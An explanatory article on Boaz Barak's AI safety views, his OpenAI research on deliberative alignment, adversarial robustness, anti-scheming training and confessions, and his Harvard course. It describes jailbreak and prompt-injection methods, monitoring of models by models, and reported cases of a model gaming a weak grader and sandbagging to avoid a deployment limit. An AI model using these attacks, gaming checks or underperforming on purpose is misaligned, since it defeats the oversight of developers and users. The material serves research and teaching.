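In a 2026 forum comment on the value of working inside an AI company, Barak wrote that even full access to a lab's internal information would teach a researcher less than running their own experiments there. He added that OpenAI was not necessarily the best place for every safety researcher. He advised people to choose work with a measurable benefit within a few years, since he considered anything later too uncertain.

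### Six claims about safety

A year after the move, Barak set out his position in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He now expected AI to reach the technical level of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human ability across most intellectual work, within two to four years. He made six claims:

1. AI safety will not solve itself.
2. An "AI scientist" will not solve it either.
3. Alignment means reliable and reasonable compliance, rather than love of humanity.
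4. Detection is more important than prevention.
5. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment.
6. Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

Barak's first claim is a reply to people who expect the market to provide safety. Airlines had a strong incentive to avoid crashes, yet the death rate per kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about a hundred, and he thinks AI is moving too fast to allow that much time. He did agree with them that alignment is itself a capability, which users will pay for. A reader objected that alignment concerns what a system is inclined to do, not what it is able to do. Barak replied that obeying a ban on designing chemical weapons 99.999% of the time is also a capability. Another reader responded that being able to behave well doesn't mean doing so, since armed robbers are capable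 of not robbing people.

Barak's second claim is about the plan to build an expert AI researcher, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful AI. He expects no pause for this, because companies will have put AI into high-stakes uses long before it becomes a superhuman safety researcher. He also thinks that safety, like computer security, needs many layers of protection rather than one brilliant idea. A reader asked why an AI scientist could not supply many ideas, and Barak did not reply. The question is fair, but it doesn't address his point about timing.

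Barak wrote most about compliance. He wants a model to strictly follow the clear parts of its specification, the written statement of how it should behave. Where the text is unclear, the model should do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. He compared this to a legal system, which relies on hundreds of thousands of pages of rules and on courts to interpret them, rather than deriving everything from one moral principle. A judge may use general principles to fill gaps in the law, but not to overrule a clear law.

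Barak acknowledges that a compliant AI would not do what the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, despite what his instruments showed and his orders required. Barak accepts this drawback because he wants people to decide when to break the rules.

One reader argued that models should care about humanity anyway, since people often cannot put what they want into words. The reader's example was that "make my life meaningful" is hard to specify, unlike "make me money". The reader also cited an experiment by Kundu and colleagues, in which training a model on the single principle of doing what is best for humanity made it about as harmless as training it on many specific rules. Barak replied that he does want models to care about people, but that this care should guide them only where instructions are unclear or conflict.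 He wrote that people may sometimes be right to break the law for moral reasons, but that he does not want to give AI the same privilege.

Another reader pointed out that an obedient AI requires more trust in whoever writes the specification, because that person could turn it into a personal servant. Barak agreed that control over computing power would be crucial. He hoped that institutions that answer to the public would hold most of that control, as they largely do now over weapons and money. That depends on politics, and better training methods cannot guarantee it.

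To support his claim about detection, he quoted his former Microsoft colleague Butler Lampson, who used to say that an alarm protects a house from burglars better than a lock does. If a model only refuses dangerous requests, an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If the company also watches for suspicious requests, the attacker has to escape notice every time. For example, if a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A monitor that notices only 5% of such requests has about a 0.6% chance of missing all 100. Detection also suits questions that most people ask for good reasons, because the company can investigate suspicious cases without refusing everyone. But it requires surveillance of users, and Barak called the conflict with privacy an urgent research problem.

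A critic who agreed with the conclusion found the example odd, because misuse of chatbots by the public was only a tiny part of the danger. The critic thought detection mattered because catching an AI scheming against its developers would be strong evidence and might change what companies and governments do. Barak answered that he prefers examples that already exist, and that some detection will always be necessary in a world where a few AIs are misaligned.

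On interpretability, he argued that people already keep corporations and complex software in line without fully understanding them. He suspects a model's real workings are too messy for any explanation to be both simple and 99.999% accurate, though he thinks interpretability is useful for diagnosis. The natural objection is that a model pretending to be aligned would pass every outside test. Barak treats this as a robustness problem, since such a model follows its specification during tests but not elsewhere. This describes the problem clearly but doesn't explain how a tester could detect such a model.

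The sixth claim relies on the comparison with North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and could have dominated the world of 200 years ago, but is a poor and isolated state today. Barak argues that the harm an agent can do depends on its power relative to others, so aligned AIs should be able to contain unaligned ones if they have far more computing power. One critic answered that superintelligence might produce a century of dangerous inventions in five years, and that the defenders would have to cope with all of them. Another gave the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Barak thought that 5,000 biologists working on defence would have a good chance against 50 attackers. The critic thought that even 5,000 might fail to save 30% of the population, and Barak conceded that he lacked the expertise to argue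 the case. His point about relative power is sound, but it offers little reassurance if defence takes a hundred times the resources of attack.

### Obedience, character and oversight

Barak named his view of alignment in the June 2025 essay "Machines of Faithful Obedience". The title echoes "Machines of Loving Grace", an optimistic essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Barak also begins optimistically, pointing to technology's long record of doing far more good than harm. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that his technical research aims to build machines of faithful obedience, with good values but no tendency to "legislate from the bench", a phrase critics use for judges who make law instead of applying it.

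On 27 January 2026 he published "Thoughts on Claude's Constitution", about the document in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants its Claude models to have. In July, in "It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?", he called the constitution's section on concentrations of power thoughtful. But he thinks that relying on a model's character to prevent a power grab is "doomed to fail". A model inside a classified system has only the information its users give it, which is usually not enough to determine whether its task is part of a coup. He also does not want an AI version of Edward Snowden deciding which secrets to leak, though he thinks Snowden's own revelations were good for civil liberties. He thinks a model should show the everyday decency of a neighbour who helps carry the groceries, and should leave heroic acts to people.

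He proposes oversight instead. AI monitors can read more documents than any human inspector, and operators can erase what the monitors have learned, which makes it safer to show them secrets. He also wants legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI systems. This partly answers the reader who worried about obedient servants. But he warns in the same essay that legislatures and courts, which his remedy depends on, have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI.

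His position on values has become a little less strict, or at least he now states it less strictly. In another comment from 2026, Barak wrote that he is not an "intent alignment absolutist". Instructions can never cover every case, so a model needs good values to interpret them and to handle unforeseen situations.

### Models that monitor models

Barak now relies less on the argument about short and long horizons than he did in 2022. In the July essay, he mentioned an OpenAI model that had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. Its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before its answer) was 125 pages long even in summarised form. He took this as clear evidence that the model could make and carry out long-term plans. By the definition he and Edelman had used, a proof is still a short-term goal, because mathematicians can judge it on its own merits. The result therefore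 does not refute the old essay, but Barak no longer assumed that AI would be poor at planning.

He now counts on "bounded misalignment". A model may misunderstand a task, do what the request literally says but miss its purpose, or break an obvious rule in order to finish. In his experience, it does not pretend to do the task while working towards an unrelated goal of its own.

If this is right, one copy of a model can check another. Barak noted that he would never ask a student to supervise his twin brother's exam, yet AI companies do the equivalent all the time. It works because each copy follows its own instructions, even when they are to report on another copy. More monitors then give more protection. If each one independently catches 80% of violations, three together miss fewer than 1%. Copies of the same model probably share some blind spots, so the real gain is smaller, and Barak suggests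 varying their prompts. Adding monitors would not help if all the copies shared a hidden goal.

In March he had called this perhaps the most important good news in AI safety, because it means alignment can keep improving after models become too capable for people to supervise directly. He also thought alignment was improving more slowly than the stakes were rising. He does not claim to have proved that misalignment is bounded or that it will stay bounded. Misalignment could stop being bounded if models developed lasting goals that were the same in every role. He also warns companies against deploying a model as a single entity that talks to everyone and remembers everything.

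The objection from 2022 still applies, because a model that hid its goals well enough would look just like one with bounded misalignment. Barak hopes that monitoring models throughout training will catch any scheming while they are still bad at it. This should work if the ability to deceive develops gradually, but may fail if it appears suddenly.

He still thinks an AI takeover is unlikely, although he says he cannot rule it out. If the transition to AGI goes badly, he expects a "hot mess" in which job losses, a terrorist attack, panicked restrictions and an arms race make one another worse. In March he called a pause neither feasible nor practical, and doubted that governments would use the time well. In July he kept those doubts but wrote that a pause which countries could verify should be among the options. He has consistently believed that people should stay in charge. In 2022 he predicted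 that AI would be more capable as an engineer than as a chief executive. By 2026 he was saying that "AI should serve humanity, not lead it", which is a view about how people should choose to use AI rather than about what it can do.

He applied the same belief to his own profession in *Math after AI* (August 2026). His favourite activity had long been to sit with a blank sheet of paper and think about mathematical questions, and he wrote that he feels both excitement and grief at what AI is doing to that work. He rejected a call for mathematics departments to favour papers written without AI, arguing that anyone who cares about applications cannot ignore what AI discovers. But he wants human mathematicians to continue, both because they teach and because nobody can predict which questions will turn out to be useful. For example, G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use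 for number theory or relativity, but cryptography now depends on number theory, and satellite navigation depends on relativity.

Barak expects people to be able to follow what AI finds. He had already argued in 2022 and 2023 that undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, even though it took generations of brilliant scientists to discover. Good abstractions make this possible, and he thinks AI can produce them too. He accepts that mathematicians may not check every step of a proof, just as nobody now checks by hand a computer's multiplication of two large numbers.

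## What has he worked on at OpenAI and taught at Harvard since 2024?

Barak's title at OpenAI is "member of technical staff," which the company gives to many kinds of researchers and engineers, so it reveals little about his work there. According to his forum profile, he is on the alignment team. The profile does not mention the Superalignment team. OpenAI set up that team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and disbanded it in May 2024, four months after Barak arrived.

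In a 2026 forum comment, Barak wrote that safety and alignment staff at OpenAI do not feel disempowered, though he realised it might look otherwise from outside. He did not expect outsiders to take his word and hoped the company would show improvement "with deeds rather than words". A series of joint papers is the best public evidence of his own work.

### Deliberative alignment

Barak is the fifth of fifteen authors on "Deliberative Alignment" (December 2024), whose first author is Melody Guan. The paper describes a method for training a model to follow a written specification, which is the kind of alignment he favours.

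Earlier training methods also used written rules, but only to label the training data. People or another AI model judged answers by the rules, and the model being trained had to infer the rules from those judgements without seeing them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) names this as one cause of safety failures. Another is that models had to answer at once, with no time to think about a borderline request.

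The new training has four steps:

1. Engineers train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. They give it safety-related requests together with the relevant part of the specification. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, then an answer. A grader model, which also has the specification, filters out poor examples.
3. They delete the specification from the remaining examples and train the model on them. The model now has to reason about rules that are no longer in front of it, so it learns what they say.
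4. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests, and the same grader rewards it for following the specification.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police being able to trace them. The user encoded the request by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and told the model not to print the decoded text. OpenAI's o1 model decoded the message in its chain of thought, identified the attempt to trick it, cited the rule against helping people break the law, and refused.

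OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One test, StrongREJECT, uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Another, XSTest, measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would do perfectly on the first test but fail the second. OpenAI reported that o1 gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests than the other models. None of the other three was a reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning the specification and how much came from having time to think.

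### Longer reasoning as a defence

Barak's share of the work is clearest in a January 2025 paper, because he, Wojciech Zaremba and Evgenia Nitishinskaya contributed equally to it. The paper, which has eight other authors, is about adversarial robustness, a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail.

The standard defence is adversarial training. Engineers choose a set T of possible alterations to an input. For each training example x with correct answer y, they look for the alteration t in T that causes the largest error, and they train the model f to reduce that error. In symbols, they minimise the average over training examples of max_{t in T} L(f(t(x)), y), where L measures the error. But they have to choose T in advance, and attackers then find alterations outside it.

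In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model resists attacks better if it reasons for longer. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, did no adversarial training for these tasks, and gave the models no information about the attacks.

Most of their tasks had a clear right answer. In one group of tests, the model received a mathematical problem and a passage it was told to ignore. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7. One attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. When the goal was the correct answer times 7, the success rate rose at first. Zaremba and colleagues think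 this is because the model needs some reasoning even to follow the attacker's pattern.

They found similar improvements when the model read a web page on which an attacker had planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". The attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. Longer reasoning also helped in nearly all tasks against an attacker who could change the numbers that represent words inside the model, which an ordinary user cannot do. But the attack still worked if the attacker changed the numbers enough.

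Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tested each level on the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
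| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The lowest level is clearly the weakest. The top three levels are almost equal in the bottom row, at 21%, 20% and 19%, or 17, 16 and 15 of 80 prompts. Even at the highest level, testers broke through after about 23 attempts on average, so longer reasoning makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them.

Longer reasoning did not help a model defend against another language model that reworded harmful requests. The attacker had up to 25 attempts, with feedback on each failure, but needed only a few. It usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, for example by turning a request for help in avoiding detection into a general question about online privacy. Zaremba and colleagues attribute its success to a mismatch between the test's grader and the defending model's policies, which may allow an answer to the reworded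 question. That explanation is reasonable, but users can still get some of the information they wanted by rewording their requests.

Like Barak's essay on safety, the paper compares the model to a judge. More time helps a judge apply a clear law, but it cannot make a vague law clear. The model also has to know the rules and distinguish its instructions from the other text it reads, and the experiments did not address either requirement.

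Reasoning models also have a new weakness, which is that an attacker can try to make them cut their reasoning short. Zaremba and colleagues called this attack "Think Less" and found that it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A developer can at least detect the attack by looking for unusually short reasoning.

Later work supports the main result but narrows it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 benefit too. But if the attacker can see the reasoning, more of it makes the model less robust, probably because each extra step is another chance to reveal something harmful. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, and that even light training on attacked data increases the benefit. Longer reasoning therefore works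 better alongside adversarial training than in place of it.

### Training against scheming

In September 2025, Barak announced "our paper on scheming" on LessWrong. The paper, "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training", was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. A scheming model secretly pursues a goal its developers did not intend, for example by lying about what it has done or deliberately failing a test. The researchers examined whether deliberative alignment could train models not to scheme.

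*Norms at a Price* (2026) lists 19 authors, with Bronson Schoen first and Barak seventeenth. In machine learning, the last places often go to senior researchers who advised on a project, but the order alone does not show what he contributed.

Research of this kind is hard to interpret because a model may notice that it is being tested, and Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that large language models often do. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of cases when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises half of all tests, researchers will measure a rate of 5%. If training then raises that share to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate will fall to 1%, although the model is as dangerous in real use as before. *Norms at a Price* argues more broadly that alignment through reinforcement learning can promise "conditional compliance at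 best".

### Confessions

Another way to find hidden misbehaviour is to have the model report on itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. After the model answers a user, a system message asks it for a confession. The model then lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

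A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward never affects the reward for the answer. Rewards for ordinary answers combine many factors, such as correctness, style and safety, and a model may learn to produce answers that only look good to the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. If admitting to this lowered the model's total reward, training would teach the model to hide it. Because the rewards are separate, the model keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

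A confession grader can also make mistakes, so a model might learn to fool it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explained why they expect honest confessions to earn more reward than dishonest ones. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them. The trick then earns more reward on the task. Suppose denying the trick also has a 50% chance of fooling the confession grader. An honest confession is easy to write, because the model can show exactly how the trick worked, and easy to check, because the grader only has to verify that explanation. If an honest confession convinces the grader 90% of the time, it earns more reward than a denial.

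To test this, the researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both outputs. In one task, the model had to write a letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, so the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of these failures in the answers, but the model confessed to them more often, eventually in nearly 100% of cases.

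In OpenAI's tests, which were designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of responses. The total includes responses where the model had nothing to confess. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of all responses, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI found that most of the failures to confess came from genuine confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

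Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a later, improved round of training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state clearly that it had failed an objective because of the misbehaviour. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, where the confessions appeared to get worse. In this test, the model learned that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but the motive distinguishes sandbagging from an ordinary error.

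Confessions have some advantages over reading a model's chain of thought. They work even when the model writes no chain of thought, and because grading them doesn't require the right answer, developers can train models to confess on ordinary tasks as well as special safety tests. But a confession may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. In many of the first comparisons, a monitor that used confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though some of those tests measured the influence of hints rather than wrongdoing.

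OpenAI used relatively little computation and data for this research. Confessions only report misbehaviour after it has happened. The argument for honesty depends on the grader catching enough false denials, and a more capable model might learn to predict which denials will succeed. If a false denial succeeds 95% of the time, a 90% chance of reward for an honest confession is no longer enough to make confessing the better choice.

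### The Harvard course

Barak first taught CS 2881R, a graduate-level course on AI alignment and safety, in autumn 2025. He named measurement and scale as the course's two main themes in his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). He wanted students to consider whether each danger and each safety method gets better or worse as AI systems grow.

Applicants had to complete "homework zero", in which they replicated a variant of an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. Betley's team had found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Barak offered up to $40 towards each applicant's computing costs. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, wrote in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in the interest form and about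 70 took the course, roughly half of them undergraduates.

The class met once a week for about three hours. Before each meeting, students read papers and discussed them online. Most meetings also included a short presentation by students who had run an experiment on the week's subject. For example, the syllabus, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), paired the lecture on jailbreaks with an experiment on whether more reasoning protects a model against them, an idea Barak had tested at OpenAI. For the midterm, students replicated one of five papers and added their own variation. The final project was a research paper and a poster. One group listed in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) studied how a model trained on lists of numbers written by another model can pick up that model's hidden traits, such as a liking for owls.

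The guests in 2025 included Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, an expert on attacks against AI systems; Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who works on interpretability; and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a co-author of the scheming paper. Carlini returned in September 2026 to speak about cyber capabilities. Barak also hosted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo to discuss AI that improves itself. Other guests included the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who spoke about grading and reward hacking.

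Harvard (2025) surveyed the 65 students in the first course, and 44 responded. The 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with a departmental average of 3.99. Since students had competed for places, they were probably more enthusiastic than most. They praised the readings and guest speakers. They gave the lowest rating, 3.59, to the feedback on their work, and several complained that Barak and his staff had announced assignments and deadlines late. Others wanted more technical material. Ten of the 32 students who rated the difficulty found the course easy or very easy.

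### The conflict of interest

Barak taught students to assess the safety of AI companies while working for one. He disclosed this potential conflict of interest in the syllabus and invited anyone with concerns to contact him, the other staff or the engineering school's administration. The course covered models from several companies, and he encouraged students to use several in their own work. He said he would count it as a great success if graduates went to work on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

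He also tried to invite speakers from a range of organisations, but in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, a forum post from September 2025, he admitted that this was difficult. OpenAI colleagues were more likely to accept, and he knew OpenAI's methods best. He was not yet sure how well he was handling the problem. He also said that a class exercise in writing specifications might inform his thinking about OpenAI's specifications.

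The course had a lecture on AI that improves itself in both years, and in 2026 one of the speakers was Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a prominent critic of the race to build such systems. A reader of Rinberg's account worried that a course so close to OpenAI would dismiss the danger of this kind of AI, which OpenAI has said it wants to build.

One student's criticism in the Harvard survey is harder to answer. The student wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel", left too little time to challenge the speakers, and discouraged controversy by putting nearly every class on YouTube. Inviting OpenAI's competitors does not resolve the complaint about industry work, because they are part of the industry too. Of the eleven guests for 2025 named in the syllabus and Barak's post, four were from OpenAI, four from Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and three from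 independent research organisations.
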